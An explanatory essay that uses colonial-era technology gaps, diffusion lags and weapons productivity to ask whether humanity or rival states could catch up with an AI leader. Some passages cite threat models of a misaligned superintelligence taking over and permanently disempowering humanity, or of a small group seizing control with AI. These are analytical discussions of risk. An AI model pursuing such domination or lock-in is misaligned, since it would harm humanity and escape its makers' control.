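# Closing technology gaps in the colonial era and under self-improving AI

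## The colonial comparison and how to measure a gap

A technology gap is the difference in capability between a party with the most advanced technology of its time (the leader) and a party behind it (the follower). Between about 1500 and 1914, such gaps helped European states conquer or colonise most of the world's land. Most of the colonies that remained in 1945 became independent over the following decades, and some later mastered the technologies that had helped Europeans rule them. India, the most populous of these former colonies, now builds its own nuclear weapons and space rockets.

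Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take two opposite lessons from this history. Some think the conquests show what a machine far more capable than people might do to humanity. Others expect domination by an AI, or by whichever state or company leads in AI, to end, as the empires did. The second lesson assumes that followers can learn faster than the leader advances, which they must do to catch up.

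### What the empires had

Europeans are usually said to have controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The economic historian Philip Hoffman uses both figures in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), but he also recalculated them because the older book they come from cites no source. He got 83.0 to 84.4% for 1914. For 1800 he got 36 to 51%, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. Both of the usual figures include Europe itself (8% of the land), the Russian Empire, and former colonies that had already broken away, such as the United States. The share of the world's land governed from a distant European capital was therefore well below 84% in 1914.

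Hoffman attributes Europe's conquests mostly to what he calls the gunpowder technology, a broad category that covers firearms, artillery, armed ships and fortresses, as well as the drill, supply and administration that made them effective. The Portuguese used it to take the port of Malacca, although the defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. Industrialisation came too late to explain the first third of the conquests, since in 1800 it had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. Disease killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, but it does not explain the conquests in Asia, where people had the same immunity as the Europeans.

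The Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians all had early access to the same weapons as the Europeans, who pulled ahead by improving them faster. In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, an interview about the book, Hoffman describes the process as a tournament in which rulers of small neighbouring states spent heavily on war, learned from their mistakes on the battlefield, and copied whatever worked for the enemy. Eloranta (2016), reviewing the book, accepts that this spending produced sustained productivity growth in the European military sector, and that China, which invested less consistently, fell behind, as its defeats in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars showed. Eloranta also thinks Hoffman makes too little of cheap loans and of raw materials such as coal. Technology was therefore probably the largest single cause of European dominance, though not the only one.

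### The argument in steps

No standard statement of the hopeful argument exists. Built up from its premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Empires dominated other peoples largely because they held a great advantage in technology, above all in weapons.
2. Those peoples could learn whatever their rulers knew. Over decades or generations they acquired the weapons, and then the industries that produce weapons.
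3. As the advantage shrank, ruling them came to cost more than the empires could or would pay, and the domination ended.
4. An AI that dominated humanity, or a state or company that used AI to dominate others, would also owe its position to an advantage in technology.
5. The dominated could therefore learn in their turn, and this domination too might end.

The Oman Observer column *The coming fall of the AI empire* contains nearly all of this. It imagines a coming empire governed by machines and predicts that it will rise and decline as Rome and Britain did, partly because the governed learn to imitate their governors and turn the rulers' own laws and weapons against them. Westenberg (2026), in *The empire always falls*, applies the pattern to AI companies. The British Empire held about a quarter of the earth's land in 1900 and lost nearly all of it within fifty years. Unlike the column,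 Westenberg attributes the decline to changes in the conditions that had made the empire possible, which a navy could do nothing about. Neither writer spells out the middle steps, in which the followers arm and industrialise, or asks how long those steps would take against a leader that is itself advancing quickly.

The history supports the second step well, and Japan is the clearest case. According to Hoffman, Japan and the United States were the only non-European powers in 1914 that would have dared to face European forces, and Japan was borrowing European technology and military know-how.

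The third step is weaker. India in 1947 had nothing like Britain's industry or navy, and most of the African colonies that became independent around 1960 were even further behind. The Oman Observer column itself mentions two world wars that drained Britain's strength. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, an essay on the language of empire in writing about technology companies, dates the start of empire's demise to the end of the Second World War and connects it with a new norm of national self-determination. On either account, colonies could become free with much of the technology gap still open. That helps the hopeful argument in one way, since a follower may not need to catch up completely. It also weakens the inference to AI, because the rulers' exhaustion and change of moral opinion are separate causes from the colonies' learning, and each would need its own counterpart in the case of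 AI.

Domination did not end for everyone. Where settlers arrived in large numbers, as in Australia and North America, their descendants gained independence, while the displaced peoples never recovered their former position. Pessimists draw on these cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to the British in Australia, and argues that a stronger newcomer locks in a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo. The economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks social bonds. The closest precedent Carvalho finds is colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies.

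The colonial record contains both outcomes, so pointing to the better one doesn't settle the question. A hopeful reading needs a premise missing from the five steps. The dominated must be able to keep learning while the domination lasts, and they must learn fast enough relative to the leader's progress that the leader's remaining advantage stops being decisive.

### Two kinds of follower

The comparison also runs together two situations that differ in almost everything that matters for learning.

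In one kind of gap, the follower is a state or company and the leader is another with better AI. The colonial parallel is fairly close here, because both sides consist of people and draw on similar engineers and machines. Knowledge also spreads from one to the other through sale, publication, copying, hiring and theft, which economists call diffusion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a recent example in which the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied training techniques from American companies and improved on them.

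When the leader is a company, there is usually a government above it. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed by Giussani in *Toppling the AI Empire*, already describes the system the big AI companies have built as an empire, because of the economic and political power its owners have gathered. The historian William Dalrymple compares such companies with the British East India Company, which ruled much of India for profit. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* relates that the British government eventually decided the company had grown too powerful and clamped down on it. The dominant company lost its power, but this is hardly an example of a follower catching up, because rule over India passed to the British Crown and the domination of Indians continued for almost another ninety years.

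In the other situation, the follower is humanity as a whole and the leader is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Colonised peoples had the same kind of minds as their rulers and could study at the same universities; Gandhi and Nehru both trained as lawyers in London. People facing a misaligned superintelligence would lack that equality. They might need other AI systems to catch up on their behalf, and would then have to be sure that those systems were not misaligned too. The leader would also have strong reasons to stop them from trying. *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, by the campaign group PauseAI, asserts as a step in its argument that a successful takeover is permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says, more conditionally, that the result could eventually be permanent human disempowerment if developers keep building more capable and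 more numerous systems without substantial progress on alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend). The colonial argument would have to rebut these claims, and evidence about rival companies bears on them only indirectly.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers a case between these two, in which a single person or a small group uses AI to seize control of the world. The leader is human, with human rivals and weaknesses, but nearly everyone else is the follower, and no outside power remains to sell them weapons or teach them.

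### Ratio gaps and time lags

Two measures of a gap are common, and they can move in opposite directions. The ratio gap is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. The time lag is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

Income per person is a convenient example. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world puts it, adjusted for inflation, at about $52,000 for the United States in 2022, $47,000 for both Japan and South Korea, $19,000 for China and $7,000 for India. US income per person was about 1.1 times that of Japan and South Korea, 2.7 times China's and 7.4 times India's. Converting these ratios into time lags requires knowing how fast the followers grow.

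The simplest assumption is exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate, so that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose that leader and follower both grow exponentially at the same rate g. Write L for the leader's capability today and F for the follower's, so that the ratio gap R is L/F. After T years the follower has reached F × e^(gT), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The time lag is the value of T at which this equals L:

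F × e^(gT) = L, and so e^(gT) = L/F = R.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the conversion:

**ln R = g × T**

The logarithm of the ratio gap equals the continuous growth rate, g, times the time lag. For growth of p per cent a year, g is ln(1 + p/100), or about p/100 when p is small. At 2% a year, the income ratios above correspond to lags of roughly 5 years for Japan and South Korea, 50 for China and 100 for India.

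By the time the follower reaches the leader's present level, the leader has grown too, so a gap remains. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio and the lag stay the same. To narrow the ratio, the follower must grow faster. The formula should use the follower's growth rate, because that determines how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level. If Chinese income per person grew at 6% a year, it would reach today's American level in about 17 years instead of 50. The United States, growing at 2%, would by then be about 40% richer than it is today, so a ratio gap of 1.4 would remain.

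A leader whose technology improves by 1.5% a year doubles its capability in about 47 years. It is about 1.8 times (1.015^40) as capable as a follower 40 years behind on the same path. If capability instead doubles every six months, a lag of about five months produces the same ratio. The table extends the comparison to other lags.

| Time lag | Ratio gap at 1.5% growth a year | Ratio gap when capability doubles every six months |
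|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.006 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 1.015 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.08 | about 1,000 |
| 40 years | 1.8 | about 10^24 |

The bottom right-hand entry shows why a number of years means little without the rate of progress. A follower that caught up in forty years closed a modest gap by the first column of ratios and an absurdly large one by the second. The entry is not a forecast, since no technology doubles eighty times in a row on schedule. How long real followers took has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between technologies.

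The formula needs adjusting when growth is not steady. In accelerating, or superexponential, growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, for example forty years, then twenty, then ten. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth of total world output has sped up significantly over the past 10,000 years. When growth accelerates, there is no single g, but the conversion still holds if g is the follower's average growth rate over the time it takes to reach the leader's current level. A constant lag in years then corresponds to a widening ratio.

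None of this arithmetic shows how much power a given ratio confers. A ratio of 1.8 in weapons productivity means, roughly, that one side gets 1.8 times as much military equipment or firepower from the same outlay. AI capability has no settled unit. It can be measured by the computing power a system needs to reach a fixed test score or by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the same two systems can be far apart on one scale and close on the other. Even on a single scale, ratios do not reliably predict domination. Pizarro's 167 men crushed an Inca imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, thirty or more times their number, which Hoffman attributes to swords, lances and horses together with surprise, discipline and experience. India's income per person is a seventh of America's, and no foreign power governs India. A five-month lag in AI and a forty-year lag in gunmaking may both produce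 a ratio of 1.8, but one could be trivial while the other decides a war.

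## How long followers took to catch up

A country catches up in a technology in stages. It first acquires the technology, then comes to use it as heavily as the leader does, and may eventually make it or improve on it. Economists have measured when dozens of civilian technologies arrived in countries across most of the world and how heavily they were used. The evidence on making and improving technologies, especially weapons, consists of individual cases.

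### From invention to first use

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

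Nobody kept a register of when each technology reached each country, so both studies infer the date from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, the curve they fit is

**ln y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)**

Here y is the amount in use in year t (tonnes of shipping, say, or the number of telephones), v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b is a steady growth rate. The last term makes the curve steep just after arrival and flatter later, because it adds c/(t − v − D) to the annual growth rate. If c is 1, the extra growth is 20% a year five years after arrival and 2% after fifty. A country where growth in use is still slowing sharply must have started recently, and the estimate of D is the value that best fits the bend in the curve. The full version also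 allows for national income.

In the 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn estimate when steam and motor ships arrived in different countries. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the American adoption curve fits an arrival in 1813. The curves for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria fit arrivals in 1868, 1901 and 1959. Japan had owned steamships for decades by 1901, so these dates describe the general course of adoption, not when the first ship appeared. Adoption lags are counted from invention, so even the leader has one, in this case 25 years. A country with a lag of 45 years therefore started less than 45 years after the leader.

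The method often fails. Fink and colleagues had data on 2,233 country-technology pairs but kept only the 57% that gave a plausible and reasonably precise estimate. Some of the discarded estimates put a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention.

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has shortened a great deal. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster, on average, for every decade later that it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Fink and colleagues find that lags fell most in poorer countries. Their estimates imply that a technology invented a century after another has a lag about 70% shorter in developing economies and about 50% shorter in advanced ones.

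Some of the fall is probably an artefact. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks date from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country can yet have a lag of fifty years, and the average excludes countries still without a network. Some recent technologies also spread slowly. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, although both figures depend on what counts as the invention (for electric cars, Fink and colleagues chose a General Motors prototype of 1973).

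*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) also finds a speed-up, using a different database and measure. It measures how long a technology takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its final level of use within a country. The typical time fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, which came on the market in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. Complex technologies and those that need customising for each buyer spread more slowly. This matters for weapons because warships and fighter aircraft are complex and need such customising.

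### Why arrival is not catch-up

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the adoption lag from the intensity of use, because a country with only one telephone exchange still counts as having adopted the telephone. Intensity is how much a country uses a technology once it has it, after allowing for the country's income. In the equation above, a longer lag *D* moves the whole curve to the right, while a lower intensity reduces *a* and moves the curve down.

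Their data cover 25 technologies in 139 countries. Adoption lags outside the West fell towards Western levels, so non-Western countries were getting new technologies sooner. However, they used newer technologies less intensively relative to the West. This relative intensity declined by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented, which made it some 40% lower for a technology invented a century after another.

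In the later estimates by Fink and colleagues, how soon a technology arrived after its invention had little to do with the size of the gap in its use. Cars arrived sooner after their invention than railways did, but the gap in use was much larger for cars.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
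| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To test how far technology could explain this widening gap, Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a growth model. The simulated gap widened by a factor of 2.95, against 3.9 in the historical data, so the model accounts for about 75% of the divergence. (Their 2013 draft gave 80%.) In the model, late arrival explains about half of the nineteenth-century divergence, while falling intensity of use drives the divergence in the twentieth. When Comin and Mestieri held intensity at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000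 were almost the same as in 1820.

This is an accounting exercise, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Still, the divergence is a serious problem for anyone who treats the arrival of a technology as evidence of catching up. In the colonies, the rulers often brought the technology. India's first passenger railway opened in 1853, under British rule, and the short adoption lag did nothing to narrow the difference in power between Indians and the British who ran the railway.

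The newest technologies may have reversed the trend. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of use of 2G mobile networks at 110% of the advanced economies' level, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. But it would be a mistake to rely on these figures.

These figures measure the share of people who live within reach of a network. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the gap is bound to narrow once the leaders have covered everyone. For personal computers and the internet, the data measure actual use, and followers were still at about half the advanced level or less. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reports that 12% of Africans had access to 5G networks in 2023, against 74% of Europeans.

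According to the same report, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. By the usual definition, its adoption lag was roughly zero. But the service ran on an American company's computers, and almost none of those countries could have built it.

### Years behind the United States

Another way to measure a gap in use is to find when the leader last had the follower's current level of use. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures this lag for ten technologies in 185 countries, with the United States as the leader. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with car data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T Ford. Countries far behind in one technology were usually far behind in the others, and in income.

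Such a gap, measured by income, can close quickly. In 1982 China's income per person equalled that of the United States in 1820, which put China 162 years behind. By 2000 China had reached the American level of 1894, so it had covered 74 years of American growth in 18 years and cut its lag to 106. Ireland cut its lag from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000, and Taiwan cut its lag by more than a century. Over the same period, Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Ecuador fell at least two decades further behind.

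Unlike the time lag, this measure is backward-looking. The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's history at the leader's pace. China did not, so "106 years behind" did not mean that China would need 106 years to catch up.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) studied about 115 technologies in over 150 countries. They found that countries' use of a typical technology converged at an average of 4% a year. If followers close 4% of the remaining gap each year, half of the initial gap closes in about 17 years and nine tenths in about 56. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

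This finding and the widening gaps in intensity of use can both be true, because the 4% measures what happens to a single technology as it ages, while Comin and Mestieri compare each technology with later ones. Followers could narrow the gap in telephone use for decades and still start further behind with the next technology.

### Buying, repairing, making and designing weapons

None of the 31 technologies is a weapon, although ships, steel and railways all had military uses. The best guide to how a country acquires weapons is an older case study, Neuman's *Unraveling the Triad*, written just after the Iranian revolution of 1979. It describes a sequence that starts with servicing imported weapons and moves through overhaul, assembly and production under licence to independent design. Adding purchase at the start and grouping the steps gives four stages: buying, repairing, manufacturing and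 designing at the frontier.

If someone is willing to sell, a follower can acquire technology as quickly as it can be delivered. Iran's air force began to modernise in 1964 with 106 American F-5 fighters. By 1978 it had about 500 aircraft, including F-14s that the US Navy was still struggling to absorb.

Iranians took about ten years to learn to maintain a new type of aircraft. American observers reported that Iranians did most of the maintenance on types that had been in the country for a decade or more, while newer types depended on thousands of foreign technicians. Neuman estimates that the fighters alone required over 10,000 trained people, about a quarter of whom needed five to ten years of training and practice. Iranians could learn individual skills much faster. At the start of 1974, Iran sent all the components of one type of jet engine abroad for overhaul, and by the middle of 1975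 it could repair all of them at home.

There is no typical time for learning to manufacture weapons, because a rifle is much easier to make than a jet. Iran had made small arms since 1924, nearly always under licence from German firms, and by the late 1970s Iranian officials described the country as self-sufficient in them. That is about fifty years for the simplest weapons, though a more determined government might have needed far less. A country can also manufacture a weapon while doing little of the work itself. Taiwan paid an extra $25 million in 1973 to co-produce 250 F-5s and did only about a tenth of the work, mostly final assembly and flight testing. Neuman argues that local producers still depend on the supplier, because they have to import components, machinery and know-how instead of finished weapons.

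*Arms production in developing countries* (Ross, 1981) counted 15 developing countries that produced arms in 1960 and 28 in 1980. Few went on to design weapons as good as the leader's. India spent twenty years with its Marut fighter before it tried anything more sophisticated. *Dependent production and exports in the third tier* (Krause, 2009) concludes that most late entrants fail to escape their subordinate position. One reason is that the leader's weapons keep improving while the followers learn. Iran decided in the early 1970s not to manufacture the F-5 because the aircraft would no longer have met its needs by the time Iran had mastered it.

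The table gives rough dates for five followers. The number of years each took to catch up depends on the starting point, which is a matter of judgement.

| Follower | Start | Later milestone | Years | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1964, first supersonic fighters | 1978, Iranians maintain most of the older types | 14 | Repairing |
| Ethiopia | 1868, defeat by Britain | 1896, victory over Italy with imported rifles and artillery | 28 | Buying |
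| Japan | 1853, arrival of American warships | 1920, first battleship anywhere with 16-inch guns | 67 | Designing at the frontier |
| Ottoman Empire | 1793, European-style army reforms | 1914, battleships still on order from Britain | 121 | Manufacturing simpler arms |
| China | 1842, defeat by Britain | 2017, stealth fighter of its own design in service | 175 | Designing near the frontier |

Ethiopia is the most encouraging case for a weak follower, because it kept its independence with weapons it could not make. Those weapons protected it for forty years, until Italy conquered the country in 1936 with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not counter. China's 175 years include civil wars, a Japanese invasion and long periods when no government could build an arms industry. According to an article in the Indian Defence Review, China took about fifty years to go from relying entirely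 on imported designs to using mostly its own, which is closer to Japan's time.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb, then the most advanced weapon in existence, spread much faster than any of this would suggest. The United States tested one in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed after 4 years (1949), Britain after 7 (1952), France after 15 (1960) and China after 19 (1964). China's income per person in 1964 was still below the American level of 1820.

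The followers had help. After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the weapon, and Soviet engineers assisted China until the two governments fell out. Each of the four governments also treated the bomb as a national priority and could concentrate its best people on a single device, whereas cars and electricity spread through millions of separate purchases.

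None of these followers was a colony, and all had physicists of their own before they started. India, which became independent in 1947, tested its first nuclear device in 1974, 29 years after the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, but its stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s, some thirty years after that test. A country does not need as many bombs as its rival to deter an attack, though, so having the technology at all counted for far more with the bomb than with the telephone.

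### Catch-up growth after 1950

The fastest sustained catch-up by whole economies came in East Asia after the Second World War. The rates below are approximate. Those for Japan, China and the United States follow economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. China's official figures are higher.

| Country | Period | Growth of income per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 8% |
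| South Korea | 1960–1995 | 6% |
| China | 1982–2000 | 6% |
| United States | 1950–2000 | 2% |

Growth at 6% a year for 35 years multiplies income by 7.7, while growth at 2% doubles it. The ratio of US to South Korean income therefore fell to about a quarter of its original level within a working lifetime. At those rates, a tenfold gap would take about sixty years to close.

These spurts coincided with faster adoption of technology. According to Comin and Hobijn, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted newer ones sooner than Latin America did. Japan had begun much earlier, and its post-war miracle was the last part of a catch-up that took more than a century. Its income per person was 42% of the average for today's rich countries in 1870 and 56% in 1920. By 1980 it was 26% above that average,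 though still a third below the American level.

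## How fast the leading powers were advancing

Japan took more than a century to catch up, partly because the West kept advancing. The hopeful argument usually depends on the colonial powers having advanced slowly enough for their subjects to learn. That was true of most of the European economy before 1800 but much less true of weapons, and after 1800 the leading powers' technology advanced faster.

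### What the price of a gun reveals

There is no continuous record of how good European weapons were, but account books recorded what buyers paid for them. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) used these prices to infer productivity, the amount producers make from a given quantity of labour, materials and equipment. If wages and the prices of iron and wood all double while the price of a musket stays the same, gunsmiths must be making it with half the inputs.

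In simplified notation, the equation behind the estimates is

**ln(p/w) = a − b × t + s₁ × ln(w₁/w) + s₂ × ln(w₂/w) + …**

Here p is the price of the weapon in year t, w is the wage of a skilled worker, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the prices of other inputs such as iron and wood. Each s is an input's share of the total cost, and a is a constant. The annual growth of productivity is b, the fall in price that cheaper inputs cannot explain. Hoffman seldom had all the prices for the same year, so he used long-run averages for the inputs and assumed the cost shares, usually half for labour with the rest split equally among the other inputs. Other plausible shares changed the results by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

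The inference works only if prices stayed close to costs, because otherwise a falling price might just mean shrinking profits. Hoffman thinks prices did stay close to costs, because small workshops made most of the guns, newcomers could enter the trade, and governments bought elsewhere when they suspected collusion.

His second method compares the prices of weapons with those of civilian goods made from similar materials, using spades in England and lathing nails in France. Changes in the cost of metal and skilled labour then largely cancel out. Relative to a spade, an English pistol cost about a sixth as much in the early eighteenth century as in the mid-sixteenth.

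| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth per year, from input costs | Productivity growth per year, from a civilian good |
|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3% |
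| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8% |

The estimates therefore range from 0.1% to 1.4% a year by the first method and from 0.3% to 2.4% by the second. In most large sectors of pre-industrial economies, productivity grew by 0.1% a year or less. English farming was one of the exceptions, at 0.2% to 0.3%. Even during the Industrial Revolution, productivity across the British economy grew by only about 0.1% to 0.35% a year.

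The highest and lowest estimates deserve little weight, because the 2.4% comes from ten prices and the 0.1% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoffman's 2015 book gives median annual productivity growth for guns and artillery of 0.6% by the first method and 1.1% by the second. Productivity doubles in about 116 years at 0.6%, about 63 years at 1.1%, and almost 700 years at 0.1%.

### Shots per soldier

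Prices leave out much of what made European armies more dangerous. To show how much, Hoffman estimated the average number of successful shots French infantrymen could fire per minute, including those without guns.

Around 1600, a soldier with a matchlock (a gun fired with a smouldering cord) could attempt about one shot a minute, and half the attempts misfired. About 40% of the infantry had firearms, while the rest carried pikes to hold off cavalry. The average per infantryman was therefore 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 successful shots a minute.

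By 1700 the flintlock had cut misfires to a third of attempted shots. Soldiers could also fix a bayonet to a musket and use it as a pike, so the pikemen disappeared and everyone carried a gun. At one attempt a minute, the average soldier fired 0.67 shots a minute. By 1750 ramrods and paper cartridges had raised attempts to three a minute and the average to 2.0 shots. The average rose tenfold in the 150 years to 1750, or about 1.5% a year (ln 10 divided by 150 is 0.015).

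The flintlock itself accounted for about 13% of the gain, and the bayonet, ramrod and cartridge accounted for the rest. A foreign ruler who bought only flintlocks would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

Hoffman gives several reasons for thinking that the price estimates are too low:

- They make no allowance for quality. A flintlock counts as the same product as the matchlock it replaced, although it was much better.
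- They usually start too late. Costs tend to fall fastest just after an invention, before many sales reach the archives. Frankfurt's records do cover such a period, from 1399 to 1431, when metalworkers learned to make early handguns with less copper. Productivity there grew by 3.0% a year.
- They leave out tactics, training, supply and most of naval warfare, where Europe's lead was probably greatest. Copper sheathing, for example, made British warships nearly 20% faster and enlarged the effective fleet by perhaps a third, because ships spent less time under repair.
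- Nail-making may have improved too, which would hide some of the progress in French weapons.

These points are persuasive, but the infantry figure can't be used to correct the price estimates, because it measures output per soldier, whereas they account for all inputs. It also counts shots rather than hits. The European frontier in weapons plausibly advanced by about 1% a year for several centuries, which is very slow compared with AI but around ten times the usual pre-industrial rate.

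### A contest among neighbours

Why did Europeans keep this up for so long when others did not? Many historians point to constant war. Hoffman regards war as necessary but insufficient, since eighteenth-century India had plenty of it as well. In his tournament model the winner takes the prize and the loser gets nothing, so both sides spend heavily. Weapons improve steadily only if four conditions hold together:

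1. Rulers fight often, over prizes worth more to them than the cost of building an army and a tax system.
2. They can raise large sums without provoking too much political resistance.
3. They fight mainly with gunpowder weapons, which still had plenty of room for improvement, and not with older ones.
4. They can easily copy one another's advances.

Western Europe met all four conditions. Its kings had learned from childhood to seek glory in war, and the kings of major states risked little personally if they lost. In 1776 taxes came to about 180 grams of silver per person in England and 61 in France, compared with 8 in China. Distances were short, and rulers could not fully enforce export bans. The Emperor Charles V, for example, could not stop gunsmiths in Nuremberg from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France.

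Elsewhere at least one of these conditions was missing. Early guns were of little use against China's most dangerous enemies, who were mounted nomads. Japanese soldiers learned to keep up continuous musket fire by firing in rows about twenty years before Europeans did, but the Tokugawa shoguns then defeated their rivals, which ended the contest. Indian rulers found it politically too difficult to raise taxes and centralise them. Innovation in these places came in bursts and then stopped.

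One consequence of the model for the colonial comparison is that copying helped the leaders before it helped anyone else. France, Britain and their neighbours took turns leading, and each new advance became the baseline for the next war. A distant ruler had to learn from all of them, and often had to hire whole teams. When Spain wanted France's improved method of boring cannon, the Swiss founder who had perfected it brought a group of skilled workers with him and obtained the right to penalise any who left.

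Hoffman concludes in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that rulers elsewhere in Eurasia had much less reason to improve gunpowder weapons or to catch up with the Europeans. If so, their slow progress before 1800 is poor evidence of how fast a frightened and determined lagging power can learn.

### The frontier speeds up

Weapons improved faster after 1815 than before, although the logic of the tournament implies that progress should have slowed. Apart from colonial wars, western Europeans spent almost 80% less time fighting between 1816 and 1913 than between 1650 and 1815.

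Hoffman's explanation is that states no longer had to fight to learn. In 1845, for example, the British tested a screw propeller against paddle wheels in a tug-of-war between two steamships. Governments and private firms could now draw on the engineering knowledge of the Industrial Revolution, and they had more money to spend. The military budgets of the six European great powers rose by an average of 1.7% a year in real terms between 1816 and 1913, excluding temporary wartime peaks.

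The new weapons changed battles quickly. In 1853 Russian warships firing explosive shells destroyed a Turkish fleet at Sinope, on the Black Sea. France began building iron-armoured warships in 1858, and over the next few years British inventors sent their navy more than 590 proposals for protecting its ships. By 1893 the German firm Krupp was making steel plate that gave the same protection as wrought iron more than twice as thick. The Prussians beat the Austrians in 1866 with breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel. The Austrians still had to stand up to load from the muzzle, which made them slow and easy to hit.

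To compare weapons as different as a flintlock and a machine gun, Hoffman uses a lethality score that the military historian Trevor Dupuy developed in the 1960s. According to the Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016), the score is the product of rate of fire, targets hit per strike, range, accuracy and reliability. The table gives growth rates from Hoffman's book, with lethality measured per soldier or crew member. The torpedo rates are calculated from his statement that speed rose nearly 8-fold and range 50-fold in the half-century before the First World War.

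| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry rate of fire | 1750–1911 | 0.3–1.1% | 63–230 years |
| Infantry range | 1800–1911 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Lethality, flintlock to rifle | 1750–1903 | 1.6% | 44 years |
| Lethality, flintlock to machine gun | 1750–1918 | 1.4–2.0% | 35–50 years |
| Lethality, field artillery | 1765–1898 | 4.4–5.1% | 14–16 years |
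| Torpedo speed | about 1864–1914 | 4% | 17 years |
| Torpedo range | about 1864–1914 | 8% | 9 years |

The infantry's rate of fire grew more slowly than it had between 1600 and 1750. The large gains were in artillery and at sea. The lethality of field artillery per gunner grew 4.4 to 5.1% a year for 133 years, a total increase of several hundredfold.

A longer series also points to acceleration. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, nearly all European or American, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. They combined projectile mass, muzzle velocity, range and rate of fire into a single index, and found that its percentage growth rate rose over 800 years. The curve is smooth partly because they chose the weight of each attribute to make the index follow a regular trend. They leave open whether the index measures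 performance.

By their figures, an English-style longbow of 1180 could shoot five arrows a minute to an effective range of 75 metres. The Brown Bess musket of 1722 had the same range and fired three shots a minute, though each shot left the weapon almost ten times as fast as an arrow. By 1870, a Berdan rifle could fire seven shots a minute to 270 metres.

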